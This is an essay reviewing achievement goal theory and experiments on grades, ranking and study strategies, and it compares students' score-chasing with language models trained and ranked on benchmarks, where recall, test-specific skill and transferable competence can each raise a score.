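# Mastery and performance goals in students, and whether chasing benchmark rank gives AI models memorised answers or competence

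## Achievement goals, benchmarks and three ways to raise a score

Achievement goal theory, a branch of educational psychology, studies what people aim for in schoolwork, sport and other activities where they can be more or less competent. Its basic distinction is between students who aim to understand the material and students who aim to do better than their classmates or to look able. One claim that grew out of the theory is that the competitive students memorise, while those who want to understand gain knowledge they can use on new problems.

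That claim raises the general question of whether a learner who is rewarded for a score learns the subject or only the answers. Developers of artificial intelligence face the same question with language models, which are programs that produce text. They compare these models by their scores on published tests called benchmarks. A high score is valuable to a developer, as a high mark is to a student, but the number alone does not show how the learner got it.

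### Mastery and performance goals

Several psychologists arrived at the distinction separately in the 1980s and gave it different names. In *Achievement motivation*, Nicholls (1984) started from what people mean by ability. People can judge their ability against their own past performance, in which case getting better is evidence of competence, or as capacity relative to other people, in which case getting better proves little. A pupil who goes from 12 to 16 out of 20 while the class average goes from 14 to 18 has improved on their own past performance but not relative to the class. Nicholls argued that people demonstrate high capacity in the relative sense by achieving more than others with equal effort, or as much with less. Being seen to work hard is then awkward, because a given mark implies less ability when it took more effort.

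Carol Dweck began instead by asking why children of equal ability react so differently to hard problems. In *A Social-Cognitive Approach to Motivation and Personality*, Dweck and Leggett (1988) proposed that the children have different goals. Those with performance goals want to win favourable judgments of their competence, while those with learning goals want to increase it. Dweck and Leggett summarise this as proving ability versus improving it. They trace the choice of goal to beliefs about intelligence. Someone who thinks intelligence is fixed has a reason to document how much they have, while someone who thinks it can grow has a reason to work on it.

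Ames and Archer (1988), in *Achievement Goals in the Classroom*, settled the vocabulary by treating the rival pairs of terms as a single distinction between mastery and performance goals. People with a mastery goal aim to develop competence, which they measure against the task itself or their own earlier level. People with a performance goal aim to show competence or do better than others.

Ames and Archer applied the distinction to classrooms as well as pupils. In a mastery classroom, success means progress and mistakes are part of learning, while in a performance classroom, success means high grades and ranking high among classmates, and mistakes cause anxiety. They asked pupils how far they agreed with statements about their class, such as "Making mistakes is a part of learning" and "Only a few students can get top marks". The second statement describes a grading rule rather than a motive.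 If a scoring system shapes students' goals, it presumably does so through rules like this one.

The founders of achievement goal theory expected mastery goals to do at least as well as performance goals on every desirable outcome. *Achievement Goal Theory at the Crossroads* (Senko, Hulleman and Harackiewicz, 2011) sets out their reasoning, part of which is that only some students in a class can outperform the rest, whereas everyone can in principle learn something or get 80% of the problems right. Mastery goals should therefore be easier to attain, leave more students feeling competent, and lead to better results.

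An older distinction in the psychology of motivation then complicated the picture. People may seek a success or try to prevent a failure, and psychologists call these approach and avoidance. Andrew Elliot and colleagues first split performance goals this way. Elliot and McGregor (2001), in *A 2 X 2 achievement goal framework*, split mastery goals as well, which gave four goals. Their questionnaire has three items for each, and LearnLab's *Achievement Goals*, a reference page on the theory, reproduces all twelve. One of each kind:

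| Goal | What the student wants | Questionnaire item |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery-approach | to learn or improve | "I want to learn as much as possible from this class" |
| Mastery-avoidance | not to miss learning or lose skill | "I worry that I may not learn all that I possibly could …" |
| Performance-approach | to do better than others or look able | "It is important for me to do better than other students" |
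| Performance-avoidance | not to do worse than others or look incompetent | "My goal in this class is to avoid performing poorly" |

The items don't fit the scheme exactly. "I worry" describes a feeling rather than an aim, and the performance-avoidance item doesn't mention other students, so a pupil who fears falling below their own standard could agree with it. A 2008 revision of the questionnaire changed both. Belenky (2013), in *The Effect of Achievement Goals on Self-Explanation and Transfer*, quotes the newer wordings: "My aim is to avoid learning less than I possibly could" and "My goal is to avoid performing poorly compared to others".

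Success at a mastery goal can be measured against the task or against oneself. *Achievement Goals* (Butera, Dompnier and Darnon, 2024) gives the examples of a child who solves five maths exercises without a mistake and an athlete who improves their marathon time. The equivalent for a performance goal is a pupil's place in the class maths ranking. Later versions of the theory separate the task from the self, which gives six goals. Four are enough for most of the research on how students learn, and much of it uses only the approach forms.

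None of these labels describes a way of studying. LearnLab points out that a student who wants to avoid looking bad may still prepare hard for a test. A student can also hold mastery and performance goals at the same time. Only evidence about how students study can therefore show whether competitive students rehearse facts while mastery-minded ones look for explanations.

### Outperforming others or looking able

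Theorists have never agreed on what a performance goal aims at. *Performance-approach goal effects depend on how they are defined* (Senko and Dawson, 2017) gives the original definition as striving to demonstrate competence to outsiders by outperforming peers. This combines two aims that a student can have separately. Senko and colleagues call wanting to look able an appearance goal and wanting to beat others a normative goal. A boy who picks the easy worksheet and finishes it where the teacher can see has an appearance goal, which he can meet without beating anyone. A girl who checks her marks against the class list and tells nobody has a normative goal.

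Questionnaires differ in the same way. Butera and colleagues quote a normative item, "I try to do better in my courses than other students", and an appearance item, "I like school work that lets me show how smart I am". For years researchers reported results from both kinds of item as results on performance goals.

Dweck treats the judgment of competence as the core of a performance goal and comparison with peers as optional. *Clarifying achievement goals and their impact* (Grant and Dweck, 2003) therefore distinguishes goals linked to ability from normative ones. Nicholls had included comparison in the goal because onlookers often judge ability by it. Elliot, Senko and Harackiewicz doubt that showing competence belongs in the goal at all. They define achievement motivation as striving to be competent, by whatever standard, and treat wanting others to notice as a wish about the social consequences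 of being competent. One student may want to come first because of that wish and another because they enjoy competition, but both have the same goal.

Korn and Elliot (2016), in *The 2 × 2 Standpoints Model of Achievement Goals*, offer what seems the clearest distinction. They separate whether a person wants to develop or demonstrate competence from the standard used to judge it, which can be the task, the person's own past or other people. The goals of the 1980s combined the two. Mastery meant developing competence by a task or personal standard, and performance meant demonstrating it by comparison with others. Separating them allows for cases the old pair could not describe, such as a trainee pilot who wants to demonstrate competence to an examiner against a fixed list of manoeuvres, without being compared with other trainees.

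The distinction matters because the two goals can lead students to behave differently. A student with a normative goal needs higher marks than other people, and understanding the material may be the best way to get them. A student with an appearance goal can instead avoid any question that might expose ignorance. Items measuring the two goals correlate with grades in opposite directions, so a claim about "performance goals" means little unless we know which items the researchers used. Bong, Park and colleagues argue in *Achievement Goals Revisited* that the narrower definitions leave out people's motives for evaluating themselves, and that the controversies persist partly for that reason.

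### Training and testing a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. In the first stage of training, a program runs the model on passages from an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code. The program compares the model's probabilities with the text that actually came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that text slightly more probable. Large models have many billions of these numbers.

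The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right piece. Suppose the passage is "seven times eight is fifty-six" and, for simplicity, "fifty-six" is a single piece. If the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. At 0.9, the penalty is 0.11. It falls by the same amount whether the model has stored the sentence or developed some way of multiplying, so we can't distinguish the two from the penalty on training text.

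In post-training, which follows this first pass, developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. They also score answers the model generates and adjust the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For an arithmetic problem, the score can be simply 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

Developers use benchmarks to measure how good the resulting model is. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, typically the percentage correct, and it lets people compare models on equal terms. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by these scores. A score is useful as an estimate of how the model would do on questions outside the set, not because anyone needs those particular questions answered.

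Held-out questions, which are set aside before training and kept out of the training data, are meant to protect that inference. If a model gets 95% of the questions it trained on right and 60% of the held-out ones, most people would trust the 60% score. This protection can fail in two ways. The held-out questions may get into the training data anyway, for instance because somebody posted them on a website that the developer later copied. Researchers call this contamination. Developers may also try forty versions of a model and keep the one with the best held-out score. Even though no version trained on those questions, the winner may have been chosen partly because it happened to suit them, so its score will tend to be slightly too high.

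### Recall, test-specific skill and competence

An invented example shows the ways a score can rise. A teacher sets a test of two-digit multiplication but, out of habit, only uses squares of numbers ending in 5. Last year's paper, which is in circulation, contained 15 × 15, 35 × 35, 45 × 45, 65 × 65 and 95 × 95. This year's will contain 25 × 25, 55 × 55, 75 × 75 and 85 × 85.

Ana has learned last year's answers by heart. She writes 1,225 for 35 × 35 because she has met the question. This is recall.

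Ben has noticed that he can square a number ending in 5 by multiplying the tens digit by the next whole number and writing 25 after the result. For 35 × 35, he works out 3 × 4 = 12 and answers 1,225. This works because (10*a* + 5)² = 100*a*(*a* + 1) + 25, and it gives him 85 × 85 = 7,225 even though he has never seen that question. But it doesn't work for 35 × 37. Ben has a test-specific skill, a gain that extends to unseen questions of the same test but not to related tests. Some papers on AI call this shallow generalisation.

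Clara can multiply. She splits 35 × 37 into 35 × 30 and 35 × 7, gets 1,050 and 245, and adds them to make 1,295. She can also work out how many seats are in a hall with 35 rows of 37. Her competence transfers, meaning that she can use what she learned on a different kind of problem or in a different setting.

All three get full marks on last year's paper. They come apart only when the questions change:

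| Source of the score | Old questions | New questions, same test | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (Ana) | high | low | low |
| Test-specific skill (Ben) | high | high | low |
| Transferable competence (Clara) | high | high | high |

Held-out questions from the same pool identify Ana, but only the related test can distinguish Ben from Clara. Researchers on school testing use the term "audit test" for a second test of the same subject that nobody was rewarded for preparing for. They call the part of a gain that doesn't appear on the audit test "score inflation".

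Most learners raise their scores in more than one of these ways. Suppose that after months of coaching, a class gains 50 percentage points on the old questions, 30 on new questions from the same test and 10 on a related test. As a rough estimate, 20 points of the gain came from having seen the questions, 20 from learning the peculiarities of the test and 10 from getting better at multiplication. This estimate is only as good as the match between the tests. If the new questions are harder, scores will fall on them even if nobody memorised anything. If the related test consists of word problems, a child who multiplies well but reads badly will look like Ben.

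Competence also depends on recall. Clara relies on remembering that 5 × 7 is 35, and she would be slow and unreliable without it. The difference from memorising answers is that she uses the facts she remembers in a method that also works on questions she has not seen. Skills can be more or less transferable. Clara may be lost when the numbers are fractions, so how competent she looks depends on how much the new questions differ from the original test.

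It is also harder to know which questions are new to a language model. A teacher can usually find out whether Ana had last year's paper, but a model's training text may run to trillions of words, developers often do not publish it, and a question may appear in it reworded or translated. The safest new questions for a model are those written after the developer finished collecting the training data.

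## What grades and rank do to students' learning

The most direct way to measure how a scoring system affects learners is to change it for only some of them. Psychologists have done this with grades since the 1950s, and economists have more recently done it with class rankings. Their findings seem to conflict. Psychologists have often found that grades harm students' interest and understanding, while several economists have found that students who know their rank do better. Much of the conflict comes from differences in which outcomes the researchers tested and what else they changed along with the score.

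### Learning for a test

A test can measure whether students remember facts as the text stated them, which psychologists call rote learning. It can also measure conceptual learning, which Deci, Vallerand and colleagues (1991) describe as understanding how facts relate to one another and how to find or generate more of them.

In *Autonomy in Children's Learning*, Grolnick and Ryan (1987) had 91 fifth-graders read a text under one of three sets of instructions. Children in the "controlling" condition expected a test and a grade. Those in the "noncontrolling" condition expected questions about the text but no grade. The third group was not told to learn anything.

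Both groups that expected questions remembered more facts than the group that didn't. But the graded children did worse on conceptual learning than either other group, and about eight days later they had also forgotten more of the facts. The children who expected questions without a grade did well on both measures. So expecting questions seems to have been harmless, or even useful. The harm came from the grade, or from the pressure the graded children said they felt.

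In *Quality of Learning With an Active Versus Passive Motivational Set*, Benware and Deci (1984) gave university students the same material and told some that they would teach it to another student and others that they would be tested on it. The students who expected to teach were more interested and did better on conceptual questions, while the two groups did equally well on rote questions. Preparing to teach involves organising the material and anticipating questions, which may help understanding whatever the student's motives are. Every student prepared for one or the other, so we also can't tell whether expecting to teach helped or expecting a test hurt.

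In both experiments, the rewarded or tested students fell behind more clearly on understanding than on facts, which fits the claim that people who work for a score memorise. However, the conceptual questions tested understanding of a text the students had just read, and students could do well on them without being able to use the ideas on an unfamiliar problem.

Money can even improve memory for facts. In *Money enhances memory consolidation*, Murayama and Kuhbandner (2011) showed undergraduates 44 trivia questions that few people can answer, such as what Spain's national flower is. Each student guessed and then saw the right answer. One group earned €0.25 for every correct guess. The students didn't know that a memory test would follow.

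Ten minutes later, the paid students recalled 82% of the answers and the unpaid students 78%, a difference that could easily be chance. After a week, the figures were 53% and 42%. The benefit came from the dull questions, where payment raised recall from 25% to 45%. For interesting questions, recall was 59% with payment and 55% without. To check whether the interesting answers had been too easy for payment to help, Murayama and Kuhbandner looked at the ones that unpaid students recalled only about a quarter of the time. Payment made almost no difference to those either.

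This looks like the reverse of what happened to the graded children, who forgot facts faster. One possible explanation is that the children knew about their test and could rehearse for it, whereas the undergraduates had no reason to rehearse. Another is that the chance to earn €0.25 for a correct guess puts little pressure on anybody. The experiment tested only recall, so it doesn't show whether payment affects understanding.

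### Grades and written comments

*Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (Butler, 1988) reports the best-known experiment on grades. Butler assigned twelve Israeli classes of fifth- and sixth-graders to three kinds of feedback, four classes to each. She analysed the results of 132 pupils, all from the top or bottom quarter of their class.

The pupils did two tasks in each of three sessions. In one they made words from given letters, scoring one point for a short word and two for a long one. In the other they thought of ideas, such as unusual uses for an object, and earned points for the number, variety and originality of their answers. After the first two sessions, some pupils received a one-sentence comment, for instance that they had thought of quite a few correct words, with a suggestion that they might find more long ones. Others received a grade between 40 and 99, and a third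 group received both. In the second session the pupils expected more feedback of the same kind. In the third, Butler's assistants told them there would be none.

| Feedback | Pupils | Words: session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Ideas: session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | high achievers | 18.8 | 25.4 | 24.3 | 19.4 | 25.6 | 25.0 |
| Comment | low achievers | 10.1 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 17.6 | 14.3 |
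| Grade | high achievers | 19.6 | 25.0 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 16.1 | 14.9 |
| Grade | low achievers | 9.9 | 12.5 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Both | high achievers | 19.6 | 16.8 | 11.8 | 18.7 | 14.4 | 15.0 |
| Both | low achievers | 9.6 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |

The tasks in session 2 were slightly different, so only sessions 1 and 3 are directly comparable. Between those two sessions, pupils who got comments improved on both tasks, while pupils who got grades got worse, even when a comment came with the grade.

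High achievers who expected another grade kept up their score on the word task in session 2, but they used more short words and fewer long ones than the comment group. Butler suggests that they looked for the easiest way to a high grade and chose quantity over quality. This is probably the paper's most interesting result about how a scoring rule changes behaviour, because the totals were almost the same.

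The advice in the comments does not fully explain why they helped, since pupils used it much less when it came with a grade. Among pupils whose comment suggested more short words, 87% of those who received only the comment wrote more of them in session 3, compared with 31% of those who also received a grade. Fewer than half of the pupils who received both could remember any part of their comment, while most remembered the grade.

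Butler's experiment has more serious weaknesses. She assigned whole classes to each kind of feedback but analysed the pupils as if she had assigned them individually, so a difference between classes could be mistaken for an effect of feedback. The third session came only three hours after the second, and the graded pupils may have stopped trying because they could no longer earn a grade. Above all, the pupils weren't learning a subject. They made words and thought of uses for objects, which can show effort and inventiveness but not whether graded pupils memorise material that other pupils understand.

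In a similar experiment with 200 pupils a year earlier, Butler also included one group that received praise and another that received no feedback. Comments again produced the best performance. Praise, even without a grade, led pupils to explain their efforts in terms of how they compared with others, as grades did.

*Grades Versus Comments* (Guskey, 2019) points out that writers and consultants typically cite Butler's 1988 experiment to justify the slogan "No grades, comments only!" The experiment involved only a few hours of word puzzles, which is limited evidence for such a broad rule. Its results for grades with comments also differ from those of a 1958 experiment by Ellis Page, described in Kappan, a magazine for educators. In Page's experiment, students who got a standard comment with their grade later scored higher than those who got a grade alone, and students with individual comments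 did better still. The wording of the comments may partly explain the difference, since Butler's always pointed to something the pupil could have done better.

*A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of many studies in primary and secondary schools. Students who received grades had lower achievement and less healthy motivation than students who received comments. Compared with students who received no feedback, graded students had higher achievement but still had worse motivation. So whether grades look harmful depends partly on what they are compared with. Koenka has also studied students taking a high-stakes test, and Ohio State University reports that those who received grades with comments benefited more in motivation than those who received neither.

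### Telling students their rank

If competition pushes students towards memorising, telling them their rank should make them memorise more. Economists who tried this mostly looked at exam results, and most of those results went up.

Tran and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Rank as an inherent incentive*, studied 124 students taking an English course at a university in Hanoi. The students could take a test every two weeks and learned their scores by phone. A random third learned only their scores. Another third also learned their rank among the 124, by phone so that they had no proof of it to show anybody. For the last third, the researchers also posted the ranks on a noticeboard and the university website. At the end of the course, all the students took the official TOEIC, an international English test that employers use.

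The groups started at the same level. On the final test, the unranked students averaged 604 points, the privately ranked students 656 and the publicly ranked students 680. Private ranking moved the average student from about the 50th percentile of TOEIC takers worldwide to the 60th. There were too few students to be confident that publishing the ranks raised scores further.

The private group reported studying six hours a week, 1.3 hours (about 28%) more than the unranked group. Stronger students seem to have gained more from private rank, though the evidence for this difference is weak. In a statistical model that lets the gain vary with starting score, it was about 23 points for a student who started at 400 and 68 for one who started at 600.

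The final test contained new questions, so the ranked students can't have gained 52 points by remembering answers from the fortnightly tests. But the TOEIC tests listening and reading with multiple-choice questions, in a format that students can practise. They could have spent the extra hours learning English or learning how TOEIC questions work. To tell which they had learned, the researchers would have needed an audit test, such as holding a conversation or writing a letter.

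Azmat and Iriberri (2010), in *The importance of relative performance feedback information*, studied a high school in the Basque Country where, by an administrative accident, students' reports included the class average for one year only. Students could therefore see how far above or below the average they were, and their grades rose by about 5%. Teachers might have marked more generously that year, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the same students also did better on national exams marked by outsiders. Since the school did not set those exams, students are also unlikely to have improved by recalling particular questions. The effect disappeared when the school stopped reporting the average, which suggests that the comparison made students work harder for a while but did not change their habits.

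The evidence closest to an audit test comes from *Rank Incentives and Social Learning* (Dobrescu, Faravelli and colleagues, 2019), a year-long trial with thousands of university students. Some students received private, real-time feedback on their rank in an online assignment. They did better on the assignment, and their average grade across all their course exams that semester rose by 0.21 standard deviations, although they weren't ranked on the other exams. Dobrescu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to students talking to one another more about their work, which one would not expect if rank made classmates rivals. Still, an exam in another course may reward the same study habits without requiring students to apply what they learned in the first one.

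Telling people their rank can demotivate them, as it did in two experiments by Iwan Barankay that Tran and Zeckhauser describe. Online workers who learned their rank were less likely to come back for more work, and those who did come back got less done. Furniture salespeople on commission also sold less when they knew their rank, though the drop was entirely among the men.

### Trying harder on the day

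Scores can also rise without any learning if students try harder during the test. Jalava, Joensen and Pellas (2014), in *Grades and Rank*, isolated the effect of effort by giving 1,045 Swedish sixth-graders a ten-minute maths test with no warning. The questions were the same for everyone, but the instructions at the top varied at random within each class. Some pupils read that they would be graded from A to F according to their points. Others read that the three best in the class would get an A, that 18 points out of 22 would earn a certificate, or that the three best would win a prize. A control group read only that the maximum was 22 points.

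In April, near the end of the school year, the ordinary A–F scale made no difference to scores. The two top-three rules and the certificate raised them by a third to a half of a standard deviation. In late summer, when a new year group had not yet covered all the material, the same incentives did not help on average, and the weakest tenth of pupils scored lower with them than without.

Jalava and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Let *e* be a pupil's effort, *p*(*e*) the chance of winning the reward with that effort, *R* what the reward is worth to the pupil and *c*(*e*) the cost of the effort. The pupil chooses *e* to make

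*p*(*e*)*R* − *c*(*e*)

as large as possible. At the best choice, if the pupil tries at all, one more unit of effort brings as much in expected reward as it costs:

*p*′(*e*)*R* = *c*′(*e*).

A pupil's incentive to try depends on how much effort changes the chance of winning, which is *p*′. If a pupil who usually comes fifth can raise her chance of a top-three place from 20% to 40% by working harder, she has a reason to try. A pupil who usually comes twentieth has almost no chance whatever he does, and the best pupil may win without much effort. A full ranking like the one in Hanoi gives more people a reason to try, because somebody in 80th place can still hope to reach 70th.

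When an experimenter ranks the same test that measures the outcome, a higher score may show only that people concentrated more on the day. Extra effort on the day is less likely to explain the Hanoi result, because the researchers ranked only the practice tests and the final TOEIC could help students in every group get a job.

### How schools encourage performance goals

Experimenters impose a scoring rule for a day or a semester, but pupils live with their school's rules for years. Butera and colleagues argue that people develop their achievement goals in response to what the culture and institutions around them value, and that expressing those goals to others helps keep those values in place.

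Schools that admit pupils by rank give applicants a normative goal, even those who love the subject. Suppose 300 pupils apply for 100 places, which go to those with the highest marks. If every applicant learns enough to gain ten points, the same 100 get in. A pupil in 110th place has to overtake at least ten others to be admitted, and how much she understands matters only as far as it helps her do that.

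Failing in a system of grades and ranks can also feel like a judgement on the pupil. Butera and colleagues discuss meritocracy, the belief that ability and effort decide who succeeds. People who hold this belief tend to assume that anyone who fails lacks ability or didn't try hard enough. A low rank is then embarrassing as well as inconvenient, which gives pupils a reason to hide what they don't know.

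Classrooms can create similar incentives without any selection. A teacher who reads out marks from highest to lowest forces pupils to compare themselves, but one who returns a draft and asks for a better version lets them succeed regardless of how others do. Grades may mean less to younger children, who tend to judge themselves by the task and by what they could do before. Butler notes that by about fourth grade, most children think of ability as a stable trait that shows in comparison with other people.

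There is some direct evidence that grades change students' goals. In *Why Grades Engender Performance-Avoidance Goals*, Pulfrey, Buchs and Butera (2011) told some students that they would receive a grade for a task and others that they would not. Those who expected a grade were more concerned to avoid doing worse than others, but no keener to do better than others. Adding a comment to the grade made little difference. A student who is trying to avoid doing worse than others may study very differently from one who is trying to do better.

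### Grade, rank and pressure

Everyday talk about "grading" covers several things that an experimenter can change separately. A grade summarises how well someone did. A rank compares them with other people. Either can come with pressure, for example when a teacher tells a child that she must do well. Some of the experiments changed more than one of these at once:

| Comparison | Grade | Information about rank | Pressure |
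|---|---|---|---|
| Butler: grade or comment | differs | differs | may differ |
| Grolnick and Ryan: questions with or without a grade | differs | similar | differs |
| Tran and Zeckhauser: private rank or no rank | same | differs | similar |
| Jalava and colleagues: A–F scale or no scale | differs | same | similar |

Butler's grades were in effect ranks. She converted the scores to fit a bell curve, and her assistants told the pupils in the grades group that the grade showed how they had done relative to the rest of the class. We can therefore infer little from her results about a teacher who gives an A to everyone who can solve the problems. The Swedish pupils had a scale of that kind, and it neither raised nor lowered their scores in April, at least over ten minutes.

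Tran and Zeckhauser's experiment comes closest to changing rank alone. Every student knew their own score, and those told their rank privately received no prize or penalty for it. On this evidence, comparison with others can make students work more and score higher on new questions. This is hard to reconcile with the view that comparison by itself ruins learning, although these students were adults who had chosen to take part and badly wanted to be good at English.

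Pressure is the likelier cause of the harm. In Grolnick and Ryan's study, children who expected a grade felt more pressure and understood less than children who expected ungraded questions. Flink, Boggiano and Barrett (1990) pressed some fourth-grade teachers to make sure their pupils performed well, asked others simply to help their pupils learn, and then watched how they all taught. Children did worse afterwards only when their teacher had been under pressure and had also taught in a controlling way.

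Flink and colleagues did not decide which teachers would become controlling, so those who did may have differed in other ways that affected the results. Later experiments on control with seventh-graders had mixed findings. Pupils whose teachers gave them more freedom gained more conceptual knowledge in one science unit, but in a lesson on motion, pupils with less freedom to work out the ideas for themselves learned more. Beginners sometimes need instructions, and they may learn little from a lesson that leaves them to find their own way, even if they enjoy it.

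## How each goal changes the way students study

Experiments on grades and rank compare students' results but rarely record how the students studied. Achievement goal researchers have investigated this mainly with questionnaires, asking students what they want from a course and how they prepare for it. If competitive students memorise while others try to understand, the competitive students should report more rehearsal, and the others should report more explaining and connecting ideas. Rehearsal should also account for any good marks the competitive students get.

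### Rehearsal and deep study

Much of the evidence that goals change how students study goes back to *Achievement goals, study strategies, and exam performance* (Elliot, McGregor and Gable, 1999), which reports two studies of college students in courses graded on a curve. Students with mastery goals tended to report deep study, effort and persistence. Those with performance-approach goals also reported effort and persistence, but they rehearsed the material more and did better in the exam. Students with performance-avoidance goals rehearsed too, but their study was disorganised and they did worse in the exam.

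The claim holds up so far, but the competitive students' good results don't seem to have come from rehearsing. Elliot and colleagues found that effort and persistence accounted for the link between performance-approach goals and exam scores. The correlation between rehearsal and exam scores was 0.15 in one study and 0.05 in the other, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Either result could be due to chance.

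For their 2011 review, Senko and colleagues found 24 studies that reported how goals correlated with surface strategies, such as rehearsal. The average correlation was 0.20 for both normative and mastery goals. On these figures, students who want to understand the material rehearse about as much as students who want to outperform others. Rehearsing doesn't seem to help either group's marks, since surface strategies had a correlation of −0.01 with grades.

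A correlation of 0.20 is also small. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56% of students with above-average mastery goals will rehearse more than the average student, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

These averages can mislead because many students hold both goals. Suppose wanting to learn makes students rehearse and wanting to win doesn't. Competitive students would still seem to rehearse more, because many also want to learn. To separate the goals, researchers have to estimate what each one predicts while holding the others constant.

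In *Associations between Goal Orientation and Self-Regulated Learning Strategies are Stable*, Schuetze and Yan (2024) surveyed 978 college students in the United States and Canada, repeating a 2009 study by Muis and Franco of 201 students on one course. They registered their analysis plan before collecting data. Mastery-approach goals predicted all four strategies they asked about: summarising and connecting ideas, thinking critically, monitoring one's own understanding, and rehearsal. The link with rehearsal was the weakest but still clear. The associations were on average about half as large as in the original study.

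The correlations Schuetze and Yan published also suggest that students who want to learn rehearse more, as do students who are afraid of doing badly. Wanting to beat others (a performance-approach goal) has a correlation of 0.23 with rehearsal on its own, but makes no difference once the other goals are taken into account. A regression on the published correlations, with all four goals included, gives coefficients of roughly 0.43 for mastery-approach goals, 0.30 for performance-avoidance goals and zero for performance-approach goals.

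*Examining the links between achievement goals, students' approaches to learning* (2026), a study of business students, likewise describes performance-avoidance goals as consistently associated with surface study. Grades may encourage memorising by strengthening these goals. In experiments by Pulfrey, Buchs and Butera, students who expected a grade became more concerned to avoid doing worse than others, but the experiments did not examine how those students then revised.

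The details vary in other surveys. In a survey of 1,475 ninth-graders in Singapore, which Schuetze and Yan mention in their review of earlier work, performance-approach goals went with deep study only, while mastery goals went with both deep and surface study. In a 2013 survey of 256 American undergraduates, performance-approach goals predicted surface study and mastery goals predicted deep study, as originally claimed. More recently, Fabiyi, Olaogun and colleagues surveyed 294 engineering students for *Investigating the effects of students' achievement goal orientation and learning strategies*. Students who wanted to outperform others reported using deep strategies, as did those focused on the task or on their own improvement.

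Most of these studies surveyed students only once, so students may have adopted mastery goals because they already enjoyed working through ideas. *The Relationship Between Learning Environment Perception, Achievement Goals* (2025) surveyed undergraduates three times over 18 months. Mastery goals accounted for part of the link between how students saw their learning environment and how deeply they later studied, while performance goals accounted for none. The order of events makes it more plausible that mastery goals encourage deep study, but something else, such as growing interest in the subject, could still have caused both.

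The form of assessment also matters. In Schuetze and Yan's sample, students on courses without exams reported more critical thinking than those on courses with exams (4.50 against 3.97 on a seven-point scale). Mastery goals also predicted critical thinking more strongly on the courses without exams (a coefficient of 0.60 against 0.44). An essay or a project may give curious students more room to study the way they want to.

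All of this depends on what students say about themselves. A questionnaire might suggest goals they would never have thought of, though this doesn't seem to be a serious problem. Senko and colleagues found six studies that asked students to describe their goals in their own words. On average, 43% mentioned a performance goal and 36% a mastery goal.

Students' reports of how they study are harder to trust. One small study instead had 73 undergraduates think aloud as they worked, and the experimenters classified what they did. Mastery goals were again associated with both deep and surface processing. The standard questionnaire also leaves out some of the best study methods. Schuetze and Yan note that it has no questions about testing oneself or spreading study over time, so a student who does both with flashcards could look like someone who only repeats the material.

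### Goals and grades

In many studies, mastery goals do not predict grades, while normative goals predict them weakly but fairly reliably. The theory's founders did not expect this, and it is surprising because students who explain and connect the material ought to get better grades than students who don't.

Van Yperen, Blaga and Postmes (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Reported Achievement Goals and Nonself-Report Performance*, combined 98 papers on education, work and sport, leaving out any in which people reported their own results. They also summarise earlier meta-analyses by Hulleman, Baranik and Payne, each with colleagues. The average correlations between goals and performance were as follows:

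| Goal | Hulleman (all fields) | Baranik (all fields) | Payne (academic results, adults) | Van Yperen (education) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery-approach | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Performance-approach | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Performance-avoidance | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| Mastery-avoidance | −0.12 | −0.09 | – | −0.13 |

On these averages, mastery goals predict performance about as well as performance-approach goals do, which makes the puzzle look smaller than it does in the individual studies. When the true correlation is 0.13, a study needs roughly 230 students to have a 50% chance of a statistically significant result, so many smaller studies will report no link. However, selective publication may account for part of the relationship. Across all three fields, the average correlation for mastery-approach goals was 0.15 in published work and 0.06 in the few unpublished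 studies.

The low figures for performance-approach goals come partly from mixing normative goals (outperforming others) with appearance goals (showing ability). Hulleman and colleagues sorted 98 studies by the wording of their questionnaires and found that the average correlation with achievement was +0.14 when most items were normative and −0.14 when most were about appearance. *Performance-approach goal effects depend on how they are defined* examined several other educational outcomes and also found that the definition matters.

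Van Yperen and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern. The correlation was 0.19 for a questionnaire whose performance-approach items refer only to comparison with others, and 0.07 for a widely used one that also has items about looking able. Their overall test found no significant difference between questionnaires, so the contrast is less certain than Hulleman's figures suggest.

Differences in ability do not seem to explain why students who aim for the top get better grades. Senko and colleagues looked at 24 studies that had found a link between normative goals and grades and had also measured earlier ability or confidence. Ability had a correlation of only 0.10 with normative goals and 0.08 with mastery goals. In 17 of the 18 studies that adjusted for ability or confidence, the link between normative goals and grades remained.

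Another group of reviewers found that the link often disappears after adjusting for an exam taken earlier in the same course. Senko and colleagues reply that students' goals may already have affected that exam, so adjusting for it removes some of the effect being tested. Their reply seems right, but an entrance test is also an imperfect measure of how good someone is at psychology, so adjusting for it could leave some of the stronger students' advantage in place.

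The evidence is mixed on whether mastery-minded students overtake competitive ones in courses that demand more than recalling facts. In advanced seminars that graded students mainly on papers and participation, normative goals predicted grades and mastery goals did not. Normative goals also predicted Swiss university students' results on difficult exams that required them to apply and combine concepts. But in two studies of large introductory courses that required deep understanding, mastery goals predicted grades and normative goals didn't.

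A course grade doesn't fully measure how much students learned, because it doesn't show what they will remember next year or whether they could use it elsewhere. Researchers have tested this more directly by assigning people goals in experiments.

### Studying what the teacher will test

Senko and Miles proposed in 2008 that the two groups differ less in how they study than in what they study, which they called the learning agenda explanation. The teacher decides what earns marks, so a student with a normative goal has a reason to notice the study guide, the topics the teacher keeps returning to and any hints about the exam, and to plan their study time around them.

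A student with a mastery goal doesn't need the teacher's marks to feel successful and is freer to follow their curiosity. They may learn their favourite topics very well but neglect duller ones that are on the exam, and then their grade will understate what they know.

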